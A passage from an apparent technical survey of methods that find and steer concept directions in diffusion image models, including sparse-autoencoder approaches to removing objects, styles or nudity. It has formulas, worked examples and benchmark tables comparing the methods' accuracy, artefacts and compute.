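3. Have the second network guess the direction and the strength from the two images.
4. Adjust both the directions and the network to make the guess more accurate.

Training pushes directions to have different effects, because two with the same effect would be impossible to tell apart. But a direction is also easy to recognise if it turns every image into the same meaningless pattern. This happened with handwritten digits when the only constraint on the directions was a penalty on pixel changes. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a discriminator, a third network that learns to detect shifted images, and trained the directions to fool it. With the discriminator, random shifts raised the FID of generated faces only from 15.8 to 16.7.

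The shift can differ slightly between images because a small network computes it from the current activations. In the examples shown, the shift averaged over 20 images had almost the same effect, so one vector can be used for all images.

Dalva and Yanardag (2023), in *NoiseCLR*, found directions in Stable Diffusion 1.5 from about 100 unlabelled images of one domain, such as faces or cats. They learn up to 100 vectors, each of which takes the place of a prompt. The effect of vector d_k on a noisy image xₙ is

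Δ_k(xₙ) = ε(xₙ, t, d_k) − ε(xₙ, t, ∅)

A good vector should have a similar effect on different images, and different vectors should have different effects on the same image. The contrastive loss for vector j expresses both requirements:

L = −log ( Σ exp(cos(Δⱼ(x_a), Δⱼ(x_b)) / τ) / Σ exp(cos(Δⱼ(x_a), Δᵢ(x_a)) / τ) )

The sum in the numerator runs over pairs of different images, and the sum in the denominator runs over images and other vectors. With τ = 0.5 and one term in each sum, a cosine of 0.8 in the numerator and 0.2 in the denominator gives a ratio of e^1.2, or about 3.3, and a loss of −1.2. If all the vectors had the same effect, the two cosines would be equal and the loss would rise to 0.

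The sampler steers by adding a multiple of Δ_k to its usual prediction, as it would for a second prompt. The directions work on any image in the domain, and the face directions also worked on paintings. Learning 100 face directions takes about 7 hours on one graphics card. Dalva and Yanardag could also learn directions from generated images, but these images often had artefacts and biases.

### ELROND: the variation behind a single prompt

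The newest methods find directions from the differences among images generated from a single prompt. *SliderSpace* (Gandikota, Wu and colleagues, 2025) generates about 5,000 images and computes the principal components of their CLIP embeddings. It then trains a small adapter for each component to move an image's CLIP embedding in that direction. Finding 64 directions takes less than two hours on one A100. The adapters modify the diffusion model's weights. The directions reflect how CLIP organises images, which may differ from how the diffusion model organises them.

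Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *ELROND*, take the directions from the diffusion model itself. To explore a concept such as "cat", they proceed as follows:

1. Generate 10,000 images from the prompt "A picture of", followed by the concept.
2. Pick two of the images, A and B. Add noise to A and compute the model's denoised estimate.
3. Measure the squared difference between this estimate and B, and backpropagate it to the embedding of the word "cat". The resulting gradient shows how to change the word so that the estimate looks more like B.
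4. Collect 10,000 such gradients from different pairs.
5. Decompose them with PCA, or with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each gradient as a combination of a few directions from a learned dictionary.

If x̂₀ is the estimate and J is its matrix of derivatives with respect to the word's embedding, the gradient is

g = 2Jᵀ(x̂₀ − x_B)

Suppose an image has two properties, coat colour and background, and the word's embedding has two components. The first component changes coat colour by 2 and nothing else, and the second has no effect. If B differs from the estimate by 1 in colour and 3 in background, the negative gradient is (4, 0). The background difference is larger, but it doesn't contribute to the gradient because changing the embedding can't change the background.

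Skierś and colleagues collect gradients only at the highest noise level, where the gradients are strongest. Image A is almost invisible at that level, so the estimate should be close to an average cat, and the gradient should depend mostly on B.

The method steers by adding a multiple of a direction to the word's embedding. Because each direction acts on one word, it can be used in other prompts. In a scene with a monster and a car, the method could change each separately, although strong edits sometimes affected the other object too.

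### Does ELROND find the right space?

No one knows the true set of directions in a large model, so Skierś and colleagues first trained a small model on pictures of simple shapes. Squares varied only in colour, triangles in colour and size, and circles in colour, size and position. The true numbers of dimensions were 3, 4 and 6 respectively, and the gradients gave estimates of 3, 4 and 8. For every shape, the recovered space contained at least 94% of the true space. The two extra dimensions for circles changed the images six to nine times as much as random directions did, so they seem to be real features of the trained model rather than errors of the method.

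This is good evidence that ELROND finds the right space, but it doesn't show that each direction represents a single property. A direction that mixes red with size lies in the same space as separate directions for red and size, so these measures can't distinguish mixed directions from separate ones.

On SDXL-DMD, a version of SDXL distilled to four steps, ELROND's directions changed images about three times as much as random ones of the same length. The average DreamSim distance for cats was 0.230 with an ELROND direction and 0.068 with a random one.

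Distilled models tend to produce less varied images than the original models. To restore some variety, Skierś and colleagues added a random combination of three directions to each image's prompt embedding. The table compares the resulting images with those from the original SDXL, listing FID first and then recall, the share of the original model's range that the new images cover.

| Concept | No steering | SliderSpace | ELROND, PCA | ELROND, sparse autoencoder |
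| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car | 37.6, 0.20 | 31.8, 0.47 | 26.6, 0.49 | 26.4, 0.48 |
| Cat | 38.8, 0.12 | 21.7, 0.43 | 23.6, 0.65 | 19.9, 0.49 |
| Dog | 50.3, 0.21 | 38.3, 0.58 | 33.0, 0.72 | 25.1, 0.61 |
| Monster | 104.0, 0.11 | 136.9, 0.45 | 107.5, 0.54 | 99.6, 0.48 |
| Person | 86.9, 0.13 | 41.5, 0.39 | 47.4, 0.50 | 38.9, 0.56 |

The gain in variety is large, but some of the new images fall outside the original model's range. Precision, the share of images that fall within that range, dropped for every concept except monsters. For cats it fell from 0.23 to 0.10 with PCA and to 0.13 with the sparse autoencoder. But 40 people who compared sets of images rated the PCA version about equal in quality to the unsteered model, and preferred ELROND for diversity and creativity.

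ELROND requires a lot of compute because it uses backpropagation. Given the same 75 minutes on four graphics cards as SliderSpace, it could collect only about 2,500 gradients. It still produced more varied images of cats, monsters and people than SliderSpace did, but its dogs were about equally varied and its cars less varied.

For FLUX.1-schnell, Skierś and colleagues give examples but no measurements. The examples include directions for car styles, dog breeds, and poses such as a dog lying down or a person seen from behind.

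They argue that SliderSpace misses some variation because CLIP and the diffusion model organise images differently. As evidence, they moved SDXL's prompt embedding in equal steps between two concepts and found that the CLIP embeddings of the resulting images followed a far from straight path, with an average cosine of −0.47 between consecutive steps. Points that jump randomly around a fixed position would give about −0.5, so this result may reflect random variation between images more than a curved path.

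### When the wanted concept isn't on the list

All these measurements concern the set of directions as a whole. Someone who wants to suppress a particular concept has to find a direction for it in that set, and there may not be one.

A concept can be found only if it varies among the generated images. If it appears in a share p of them, it contributes roughly p(1 − p) times the square of its effect to the variance. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a concept in half of the images and 0.0099 for one in 1% of them, about 25 times less. ELROND's PCA version drops components that explain less than about 0.12% of the variance, so it can easily lose rare concepts. This is a serious drawback for safety, because a generic prompt like "A picture of a person" should rarely produce the content that a developer most wants to suppress.

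Other concepts are found, but mixed together in a single direction. Zhang and colleagues deliberately looked for more directions than they expected the data to have, and some of the extra ones were combinations, such as "thickness and width" for handwritten digits.

A concept may also be split over several directions. Skierś and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders of different sizes on the same gradients for "monster". A dictionary of 2,048 entries had 1,497 active ones, and a dictionary of 65,536 had 9,228, so the number of directions depends partly on the dictionary size. They used the smallest dictionary because most of the additional entries stayed unused. Some of ELROND's directions have no visible effect, and others only add strange textures.

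A missing concept matters much less if the aim is variety. Gandikota and colleagues computed 64 directions from the prompt "artwork in the style of a famous artist" and compared the results with images made from the names of 4,388 artists, which had been compiled through an exhaustive manual search. Random combinations of the directions matched the range of styles in those images better than 64 hand-specified sliders. But someone who wanted a particular artist's style would still have to look through the 64 directions, and might not find it.

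### The cost of naming

Zhang and colleagues provide the best figures on how much work it takes to interpret directions. They asked 16 people with a background in computer vision to judge the directions, with two people assigned to each. The judges saw eight examples per direction, each with nine images showing the direction applied at increasing strengths. A direction passed only if the change was smooth, consistent across the examples and easy to interpret. On average, 52% of the judgments were positive for handwritten digits, 36% for anime faces, 31% for dogs and 28% for celebrity faces.

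The celebrity model had 256 directions, and reviewing them all once meant looking at 18,432 images. At a pass rate of 28%, about 72 directions were interpretable, or about one for every 256 images viewed.

ELROND's lists of directions can be shorter or much longer. For "person", PCA gave 68 directions and the sparse autoencoder gave 1,854. The table is based on someone looking at eight images per direction, plus eight unsteered ones for comparison. It compares this with the depth-of-field experiment by Wang and colleagues, who needed photographs sorted into two groups.

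| Task | Images to look at | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge 256 face directions as Zhang and colleagues did | 18,432 | About 72 interpretable directions |
| Look through ELROND's PCA directions for "person" | 552 | Up to 68 directions |
| Look through its sparse autoencoder directions | 14,840 | Up to 1,854 directions |
| Sort photographs by depth of field | About 1,200 | One direction, chosen in advance |

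For many directions, naming them after finding them takes less work than labelling images for each concept. Sorting 1,200 photographs for each of 72 concepts would take 86,400 judgements. For one chosen concept, labelling is usually better, because it is certain to address that concept and a yes-or-no label is quicker than working out what a series of images has in common. Finding a smile direction takes only a few labelled faces. If the model can generate the concept from its name, pairs of prompts are enough to find the direction, without any image labels.

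Gandikota and colleagues use a language model to name the directions. They show Claude 3.5 Sonnet several pairs of images, one with a direction applied and one without, and it describes the difference. This saves most of the human work, but the names depend on which differences the model detects.

### Checking that the name fits

A direction can change the attribute it is named after and also change others. Dalva and Yanardag tested five of their directions by measuring how each edit changed CLIP's probabilities for all five attributes. Every edit raised the probability of the attribute it was named after. The "child" edit raised the probability of "child" by 32.8 points, but it also lowered "Indian" by 37.7 and "Asian" by 14.1. They attribute these side effects to biases in Stable Diffusion. The "mustache" edit raised the probability of "mustache" by 48.9 points and had much smaller side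 effects, of at most 13.2 points.

Fifty people also rated the edits from 1 to 5 on how well they showed the named attribute and how little else they changed. NoiseCLR scored 2.65 and 3.05, ahead of the four other methods, but the first score is below the scale's midpoint of 3.

Directions that are easy to tell apart aren't necessarily easy to name. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the network identified the right direction 93% of the time for celebrity faces, but human judges gave that model the lowest share of positive marks for interpretability. For handwritten digits, the network was right only 77% of the time, but the judges found more of the directions interpretable. The judges only had to say whether a change was easy to interpret, so two of them could approve the same direction with different names in mind.

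Skierś and colleagues used the vision-language model Qwen2-VL to check what their directions change. For each method, it compared 300 pairs of images and classified the main difference as a change in the concept's own attributes in 96.7% of pairs for PCA and 97.7% for the sparse autoencoder, compared with 94.0% for SliderSpace. The directions therefore rarely change only the background or style. This check doesn't test whether each direction's name is accurate, because a direction that makes a dog both larger and darker would pass even if it were named only for size. In a stricter test, someone who hasn't seen the direction's name would look at new images made with and without the direction and pick the name from a list.

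## Sparse autoencoder features as concept directions

Searching hundreds of unlabelled directions for one concept is slow. An alternative is to build a large dictionary of directions once, using a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and then look up each concept by name. ELROND trained an SAE on gradients, but the methods below train one on the activations of the image network or the text encoder.

### Training without labels

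An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation h into a list of feature values z, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

z = TopK(W_enc (h − b))

ĥ = W_dec z + b

Here b is a learned offset, and TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Column i of W_dec is the direction dᵢ of feature i, so ĥ equals b plus the sum of zᵢdᵢ over the k active features.

Suppose an activation h has two components, b is zero, and k is 1. The dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the encoder takes the inner product of h with each. The activation (3, 4) gives the values 3, 4 and 5. TopK keeps the 5, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), so one feature reconstructs the activation exactly. The activation (4, 4) gives 4, 4 and 5.6, and the decoder returns (3.36, 4.48), an error of (0.64, −0.48).

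Training makes such errors small over a large collection of activations:

L = E‖h − ĥ‖² + (1/32) L_aux

The second term uses features that have stopped firing to reconstruct the remaining error, which gives them a chance to become useful again. The loss doesn't refer to any concept, so training needs activations but no labels.

*SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) trained two SAEs on Stable Diffusion v1.5, one for objects and one for styles, each on the output of a different cross-attention block. Each SAE represents a 1,280-dimensional activation with 20,480 features, 32 of which are active at a time. The training prompts were 1,600 short sentences about 20 objects, each used once unchanged and once with each of 50 styles, for 81,600 in total. With 50 denoising steps and 256 patches per image, that comes to about a billion activations. Training took 28 hours for objects and 59 for styles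 on a single graphics card. The reconstructions missed 18% and 20% of the variance, respectively, so Cywiński and Deja add the missing part back after an edit.

Nobody has to label anything, but whoever writes the training prompts still has to anticipate roughly which concepts will matter. When Cywiński and Deja trained an SAE on only 25 of the 50 styles, unlearning accuracy for those styles was 99.8%, and the classifier still recognised the other styles 99.2% of the time. For styles the SAE had never seen, the figures were 51.0% and 67.4%.

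### Looking up a concept by name

To find the features for a concept c, Cywiński and Deja record activations from prompts that name c and from prompts that name other concepts. Each feature then gets a score:

scoreᵢ = μᵢ(c) / Σⱼ μⱼ(c) − μᵢ(other) / Σⱼ μⱼ(other)

where μᵢ is the average value of feature i over a set. Each fraction is the feature's share of all the activity in that set. If a feature accounts for 3 of 10 units of activation on the concept and 1 of 20 elsewhere, it scores 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. A feature with 4 of 10 units on the concept and 8 of 20 elsewhere scores zero, because its share is the same in both sets.

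This method again takes a difference of means, here on shares of feature activity, and keeps only the largest entries. The labels it needs come from the prompts, so nobody has to look at the images. Cywiński and Deja use 80 prompts per object and 20 per style.

Very few features score highly, and the method uses one for each style and an average of 1.9 for each object. A simple classifier given only the selected features identified the object with high accuracy at most denoising steps. In the examples shown, the butterfly features activate only on the patches that contain the butterfly, whatever the style of the picture.

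### The search for a strength

To suppress the concept, SAeUron multiplies each selected feature by a negative number wherever its value is above its overall average:

zᵢ' = γ μᵢ(c) zᵢ

Suppose a feature has the value 2 on some patch and averages 0.5 on images of the concept. With γ = −5 its new value is −5, and with γ = −30 it is −30. Active features normally have positive values, so the decoder receives an input that never occurred in training.

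Setting γ = −1 was enough for every style. Objects needed separate tuning, with values ranging from −1 for flames, jellyfish, towers and waterfalls to −30 for cats, fishes, frogs and architecture. The list has no obvious pattern that would let a user guess the value for a new object.

The tuning takes a lot of compute. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, repeated it on another model, testing every combination of eight feature counts and seven strengths on 980 prompts. That makes 54,880 images per concept. An object classifier trained on labelled images has to grade each one, so this step still depends on labels.

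On UnlearnCanvas, the benchmark from the first section, SAeUron averaged 97.9% across the three accuracy measures for styles, compared with 91.2% for ESD, the best of the nine earlier methods. For objects, SAeUron averaged 83.7%, well behind SalUn's 94.3%. SAeUron slows generation by about 10%.

Prompts optimised to bring back a removed object considerably lowered the unlearning accuracy for objects. Cywiński and Deja argue that these attacks mostly fail in practice. They say the object stays absent but nothing recognisable replaces it, so the classifier's answer is close to random and sometimes happens to be the removed object. CLIP similarity to the object's name rose only from 0.233 to 0.240, which supports their argument.

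### Letting a prompt choose the features

Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, avoid both the scoring and the classifier by working on the text side. They train the SAE on activations from inside the CLIP text encoder. To steer, they run a short phrase for the concept through the same encoder and let the SAE pick out whatever features the phrase activates:

h' = h + W_dec (λ · z_c)

Here h is the activation of the user's prompt, z_c holds the feature values for the concept phrase, and λ is the steering strength. Adding a new concept requires only a new phrase. For nudity, the phrase is a list of words such as "naked, nude, bare", and λ is −0.5 for ordinary prompts and −0.7 for adversarial ones.

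On the I2P prompts, a detector found nudity in 17.8% of the images from unsteered Stable Diffusion v1.4 and in 0.36% with steering. The best earlier method, TraSCE, left 0.45%, a difference of about four images across 4,703 prompts. On four sets of adversarial prompts, steering lowered the average rate from 87.1% to 4.3%, compared with 5.8% for TraSCE. The main advantage over TraSCE is speed, at 3.2 seconds per image instead of 15.6. On everyday captions, steering raised the FID from 16.7 to 18.7 and lowered the CLIP score from 31.3 to 30.8. In a study with 22 people, steered and unsteered versions of harmless images were equally popular.

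The I2P result somewhat overstates how well the SAE works, because Kim and Ghadiyaram trained it on the I2P prompts. The adversarial prompts are a better test because they were new to the SAE. A separate SAE for photographic styles on the same model used about 4,000 prompts that ChatGPT wrote for 40 styles, so what the dictionary should cover was again decided in advance.

It's also unclear how much the SAE contributes. If it reconstructs well, W_dec z_c is close to the phrase's own activation minus the offset b. Steering at λ = −0.5 then amounts to subtracting about half of that difference, which needs no SAE. The published comparison doesn't include this simpler subtraction as a baseline. The edit is the same for every prompt, including prompts unrelated to nudity. At higher strengths, it can change other objects, such as the design of a bench when the edit was only supposed to make the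 scene wintry.

### ESSI: masks in place of labelled images

SAeUron compares whole images, so its averages include the background. Baker wanted to compare patches with the concept to patches without it, and to set the strength without generating thousands of test images. ESSI (Efficient Semantic Sparse Identification) does both on SDXL-Turbo, which can produce an image in one step, with SAEs that Surkov and colleagues had already trained and published. For the 20 objects of UnlearnCanvas, it works as follows:

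1. Generate 25 images for each object from simple templates, such as the object "in the jungle". Record what one block of the network adds to each patch, and encode it with the SAE.
2. Give each image and the object's name to SAM 3, a segmentation model that marks the pixels showing whatever the text names. A patch is positive if more than half of its pixels are marked. All other patches of the same image are negative.
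3. Rank the features with SAeUron's score, but compute it only inside the masks, comparing the object's patches with the patches of other objects.
4. Find the smallest number of top-ranked features that still separates positive from negative patches.
5. Find the weakest edit that makes the object undetectable at this block.

The positive and negative patches in step 2 come from the same picture, so they share its prompt, style and lighting. This makes them close to minimal pairs, which are hard to photograph, and they need no human labeling. But the patches also differ in everything else that distinguishes an object from its surroundings. For example, if bears always stand in the foreground, a classifier can use sharpness as well as fur to tell the patches apart.

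Step 4 uses a linear classifier, or probe, on the feature values. Baker first trains a probe on all 5,120 features, then looks for the smallest set of features whose probe reaches 95% of the full probe's accuracy on held-out images. If the full probe is right 98% of the time, the target is 93.1%. A binary search over set sizes up to 64 takes about six probes instead of 64. It tries about 32 features first, then about 16 if that was enough or 48 if it wasn't, and so on.

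This criterion is lenient for small objects because it uses plain accuracy. If an object covers 6% of the patches, a probe that always predicts "absent" is right 94% of the time and would pass with a single useless feature. The criterion therefore depends on the ranking in step 3 to put a good feature first.

For step 5, a second probe reads the raw activations instead of the features, so it can still detect the concept if the selected features missed part of it. Baker applies the edit to stored activations and looks for the multiplier closest to zero at which this probe still detects the object in no more than 5% of the patches where it did before. Halving the range from −50 to 0 twelve times is enough to find it. During generation, the method subtracts only the change in the selected features from the block's output, so reconstruction errors aren't added to the output.

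ESSI inserts an object by adding the directions of that object's features to another object's patches, each in proportion to the feature's average activation. As with removal, ESSI uses the smallest strength that passes a probe test, which here requires the probe to detect the inserted object in 95% of the patches. Users can also skip this search and reuse the removal strength with its sign flipped.

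### How large the saving is

Baker counts the arithmetic operations needed to choose the features for one concept. ESSI takes 27.8 trillion. CASL, which trains a map from features to edits by backpropagating through the image network, takes 56.3 quadrillion, about 2,000 times as many as ESSI. SAeUron, with its grid search, takes 250 quadrillion, about 9,000 times as many as ESSI. Setting the strength with a probe adds almost no operations.

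The operation count for ESSI looks too low, though. A grid search over seven strengths generates 6,860 images and takes 30.6 quadrillion operations, or about 4.5 trillion per image. At that rate, ESSI's 25 images per concept would take about 110 trillion, four times the stated total, so the count seems to omit at least some of the operations needed to generate them. With those included, ESSI would still use less than a thousandth of the operations SAeUron does. None of the totals includes training the SAE, which all these methods share.

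A bigger drawback is that ESSI got its best results with a strength chosen by the grid search. That takes 30.6 quadrillion operations, which reduces the saving over SAeUron to about eightfold, and the search needs the object classifier again.

### Removal and insertion scores

The removal score in the table is the average of unlearning accuracy and in-domain retain accuracy. A method that changes nothing would score about 0.5. The insertion score compares the change in the classifier's output for the inserted object with the change in its outputs for the other 19 objects. Adaptive thresholding and optimal sparse probing, both from language model research, choose features with probes on the same masks.

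| Feature selection | Removal, probe strength | Removal, grid search | Insertion, probe strength | Insertion, grid-searched removal strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESSI | 0.833 | 0.911 | 1.99 | 2.64 |
| Adaptive thresholding | 0.830 | 0.845 | 2.48 | 2.52 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.830 | 0.804 | 1.86 | 1.88 |
| SAeUron | 0.850 | 0.960 | 2.59 | 2.48 |
| CASL | 0.503 | 0.502 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

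SAeUron is still the best at removing concepts, as Baker acknowledges. The two other probe methods use as much compute as ESSI and do about as well when a probe sets the steering strength. Most of the saving therefore comes from replacing generated test images with probes, and ESSI's way of ranking features matters less. CASL's poor results may not be typical, since its inventors developed it for faces on a model with 50 denoising steps.

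ESSI also failed completely on some objects, which the averages don't show. At the probe strength, it removed frogs and waterfalls perfectly but scored 0.500 for the sea and 0.510 for birds and humans, which means those objects stayed. The features for birds and the sea were fine, since they scored 0.995 and 0.880 at the grid-searched strength. The probe had stopped too early because it checks only one block, and later blocks or the prompt can restore the object. For humans, ESSI scored 0.510 at both strengths while SAeUron's features reached 0.869, so ESSI had probably picked the wrong features.

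The insertion score of 2.64 is the highest in the comparison, but it is weak evidence. It comes from 19 images per object with a single seed, and it beats SAeUron's best score by only 0.05. The score also uses absolute changes, so an edit that made the classifier less confident of seeing the object would still raise it. Insertion reuses the removal strength but multiplies a different quantity by it, so the value has no particular meaning there. Baker notes that using the same number does not make the edits the same size.

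### Good detectors, poor controls

All these methods assume that a feature that detects a concept can also remove it. Cassano and colleagues tested this on four SAEs: SAeUron; SAEmnesia, a related supervised SAE; G-SAE, another supervised design, which they adapted from language models; and one of the published SAEs for SDXL-Turbo.

They generated an image of each object with and without suppression and compared the activations at the edited layer. At each method's median strength, many values fell outside the range that the unsteered model produces, and the lengths of the activation vectors changed even more. Normal lengths cluster around 100, but some reach 1,000 after steering. The table shows the share of values outside the original distribution, the share of vectors whose length doesn't overlap with the original lengths, and the share of images in which a vision-language model found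 artefacts.

| SAE | Values out of range | Lengths out of range | Images with artefacts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAeUron | 27.6% | 51.3% | 57.0% |
| SAEmnesia | 28.0% | 44.7% | 49.8% |
| G-SAE | 18.8% | 99.5% | 43.1% |
| SDXL-Turbo SAE | 83.7% | 100% | 61.0% |

Without steering, the same judge found artefacts in 2% of the images from Stable Diffusion v1.5 and 1% from SDXL-Turbo. If anything, the judge undercounted artefacts in steered images. On a subset of 150 images, 18 people found artefacts in 90.7% of the SAEmnesia images, while the judge found them in 39.5%.

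The size of the edit is a more likely cause than reconstruction errors. Removing an object takes a strong edit, as the horse example in the first section showed, presumably because other features and layers carry some of the same information. Reconstruction errors can't be the main cause, because the edits with the worst lengths, those for G-SAE and the SDXL-Turbo SAE, only add a multiple of the feature's direction to the original activation.

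The numbers show only that drift and artefacts occur together. Drift doesn't predict the artefact rate very well across the four SAEs, since G-SAE has nearly every length out of range but the fewest artefacts. Changing the edit while keeping the same detector gives stronger evidence.

### Replacing the patches

Cassano and colleagues do this with patch embedding replacement (PER):

1. Mark every patch on which a feature of the concept is above its average value.
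2. Mark the neighbouring patches too, since some of the concept spills over into them.
3. Overwrite each marked activation with that of a randomly chosen unmarked patch from the same image.

This method has no multiplier, so it needs no search for the right strength. The next layer receives only activations that the network has just produced, though they may be in unusual places. Picking the nearest unmarked patch should look more natural, but it removed objects less often than picking one at random.

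The table shows the average of the three UnlearnCanvas accuracies for objects, and the artefact rate.

| SAE | Accuracy, multiplier → PER | Artefacts, multiplier → PER |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAeUron | 82.29% → 84.35% | 57.0% → 16.3% |
| SAEmnesia | 91.51% → 93.45% | 49.8% → 15.5% |
| G-SAE | 89.94% → 95.33% | 43.1% → 22.5% |

Replacing the multiplier with PER, while keeping the same features, reduces the artefact rate by nearly half for G-SAE and by more than two thirds for the other two. When people compared SAEmnesia's images made with each, they preferred PER 885 times and the multiplier 42 times, and found both images bad in another 231 cases.

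The highest average that Cassano and colleagues report for objects, 95.33%, comes from G-SAE, whose training uses concept labels. It is slightly above the 94.28% of SalUn, which changes the model's weights. With SAeUron's unsupervised dictionary, PER reaches 84.35%. The 95.33% average does not account for artefacts, which remain in more than a fifth of the G-SAE images.

How much PER helps depends on the object. When SAeUron removed birds, PER lowered the artefact rate from 98.0% to 3.9%. For dogs the rate fell only from 56.9% to 52.9%, and for humans it stayed at 31.4%. On SDXL-Turbo the rate fell from 61% to 8%, but this means little because the object was gone in only 14% of the images, with or without PER.

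PER doesn't make suppression harder to evade either. Under attack, SAeUron's unlearning accuracy fell to 28.3% with PER and 34.2% without it, while SAEmnesia's fell to about 57% in both cases. In images generated from the I2P prompts, a nudity detector found 21 exposed body parts with PER, 18 with SAeUron's multiplier, and 743 without steering.

Replacement also gives up most of what steering can do, because it can't strengthen a concept, add one that is missing from the picture, or reduce one by half. It needs some patches that are free of the concept, so it works better for objects such as horses than for styles such as watercolour. If every patch is marked, it uses random noise instead.

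### Does ESSI avoid the problem?

ESSI's procedure should reduce the drift because it searches for the weakest edit that works, instead of trying a few fixed strengths, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. But Baker didn't measure whether the edited activations stay in range or how often the images have artefacts, so the results don't answer the objection.

The probe that sets the strength can't show whether an edit keeps an activation within its normal range. It only detects which side of a boundary the activation is on, and an activation far outside the normal range can still be on the concept-free side. Even the weakest edit that crosses the boundary can be very large. Suppose a patch's activation is 3 units past the boundary and the feature's direction has a cosine of 0.1 with the probe's direction. The edit then has to move the activation 30 units to cross, with a component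 of 29.8 units perpendicular to the probe's direction.

The low FID of about 10 doesn't show whether ESSI removes objects without leaving artefacts either. It compares 1,000 edited images with their unedited versions, and only 50 of them were supposed to contain the removed object before editing. The other 950 dominate the score, so it mostly shows that ESSI is very good at leaving other objects alone. Artefacts would appear in the 50 images, where a grey blob counts as a successful removal.

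Some of Baker's other measurements suggest that the choice of block affects the damage. ESSI's main results come from a block in the first half of the U-Net. At the block in the second half where Cassano and colleagues edited SDXL-Turbo, ESSI's FID with the probe strength was 55.9 instead of 9.9, and its removal score was 0.706 instead of 0.833. The extreme drift on SDXL-Turbo may therefore be partly due to the choice of block. Measuring the activations and artefacts at ESSI's preferred block would be an easy way to test this. ESSI's easily selected features could also be tried as the detector for PER, which would remove the need for a strength.

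A different way to limit the damage is to put a bound on the edit. Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning*, want to stop a model from drawing one celebrity without affecting similar ones. They train an SAE on the text encoder and record average feature values for prompts that mention the person and for prompts that don't. The direction d goes from the second average, μ, to the first, using only the features that best tell the two sets apart, and has length 1. For each text token, the edit is

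z' = z − s · max(⟨z − μ, d⟩, 0) · d

with s between 0 and 1. This resembles CASteer's subtraction, but it can never overshoot. At s = 1 the token ends up exactly at the average of the other prompts along d, and a token with no trace of the person stays as it is. Shivam and colleagues report that the method remains stable at strengths where other steering methods degrade, and that it gives the best balance of the methods they tested between erasing a person and preserving similar ones.

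But the bound applies only along d. Suppose μ is zero, d is (0.6, 0.8) and a token has the feature values (5, 0). The inner product is 3, and the full edit gives (3.2, −2.4). The second feature was inactive and is now negative, which the encoder can't produce. The edit is small compared with the one from a multiplier of −30, but it doesn't guarantee activations like those the network has processed before.

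### What labels add during training

Training an SAE only for reconstruction does not push it to give each concept its own feature. If cartoons of dogs and cartoons of flowers have a lot in common, representing both with one shared feature is more efficient. As a result, when SAeUron removes dogs in cartoon style, it also damages flowers in cartoon style. *SAEParate*, the method in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, addresses this problem.

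SAEmnesia, an earlier method from part of the same group as PER, uses concept labels during training to bind each concept to a single feature. Cassano and colleagues give its results for objects next to SAeUron's:

| Measure | SAeUron | SAEmnesia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unlearning accuracy | 87.2% | 94.7% |
| In-domain retain accuracy | 85.6% | 91.4% |
| Cross-domain retain accuracy | 74.1% | 88.5% |
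| Unlearning accuracy under attack | 34.2% | 57.5% |
| Images with artefacts | 57.0% | 49.8% |

SAEmnesia removes objects more often and does less damage to everything else. Accuracy under attack improves most, followed by the preservation of styles. Labels help to find the right feature, but the artefact rate hardly improves because the edit is still a large negative multiplier.

The PER experiments show the gain in detection more directly. When the method replaces only the patches that the features mark, and not their neighbours, the object disappears in 49.1% of images with SAeUron's features, 77.8% with SAEmnesia's and 93.3% with G-SAE's. The replacement is the same each time, so the difference must come from how completely the features cover the object. SAE features are therefore much better detectors when they come from supervised dictionaries than from unsupervised ones.

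One feature per concept can be too few. For nudity, SAEmnesia left 47 detections of exposed body parts when it used one feature and 9 when it used two, while SAeUron left 18. A combination such as dogs in cartoon style is also hard to assign to a single feature when dogs and cartoon style also occur separately. SAEParate therefore lets each concept use many features and trains their overall pattern to be similar for images of the same concept and different for images of other concepts. It weights each patch by how strongly it attends to the concept's words in the prompt, which serves roughly the same purpose as ESSI's masks without needing a segmentation model.

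The labels for this kind of training can come from the prompts that produced the images, so they take little effort to collect, but they must exist before training starts. With an unsupervised dictionary, a user can look up a new concept using a few dozen prompts, whereas giving that concept its own feature in SAEmnesia would presumably require retraining the dictionary.

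## Using text representations and language models as supervision

A supervised sparse autoencoder needs concept labels before training. A model that already connects words with images can supply the same information after training, when a user names a concept. This model can be CLIP, the image generator itself, a language model that reads activations, or an automatic scorer. The user only has to write a few phrases or questions, but the resulting direction depends on how the supervising model interprets them.

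### CLIP as the judge of an edit

Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*, used CLIP to find edits in h-space. The user writes a source phrase and a target phrase, such as "face" and "smiling face". CLIP places phrases and images in one shared space, so the change in the picture can be compared with the change in the words:

ΔT = E_T(target phrase) − E_T(source phrase)

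ΔI = E_I(edited image) − E_I(original image)

L = 1 − ⟨ΔI, ΔT⟩ / (‖ΔI‖ ‖ΔT‖)

E_T and E_I are CLIP's text and image encoders, and L is the directional loss. Suppose ΔT is (0, 1). An edit that moves the image's embedding by (1, 1) has a cosine of 0.71 with ΔT and a loss of 0.29, while a move of (0, 1) has a loss of 0. Maximising each image's similarity to "smiling face" tends to push different images towards the same result, and comparing changes instead helps to avoid this.

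A small network takes the current h-space activations and outputs the shift to add to them. Training adjusts this network to lower the directional loss and leaves the diffusion model frozen. The method needs no labelled images, but CLIP has to represent the phrase accurately, and anything CLIP associates with "smiling" can end up in the edit.

To edit a photo, the sampler first runs backwards to find the photo's starting noise, then generates the image again in three phases. In the early steps, it adds the shift only when computing the denoised estimate x̂₀. It adds no shift in the middle or last steps, and in the last steps it mixes in fresh noise. Shifting only x̂₀ requires a second network pass, which may not be worthwhile, since Haas and colleagues got very similar edits in one pass by rescaling the direction. *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) still builds on the three-phase process.

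### Concept Sliders

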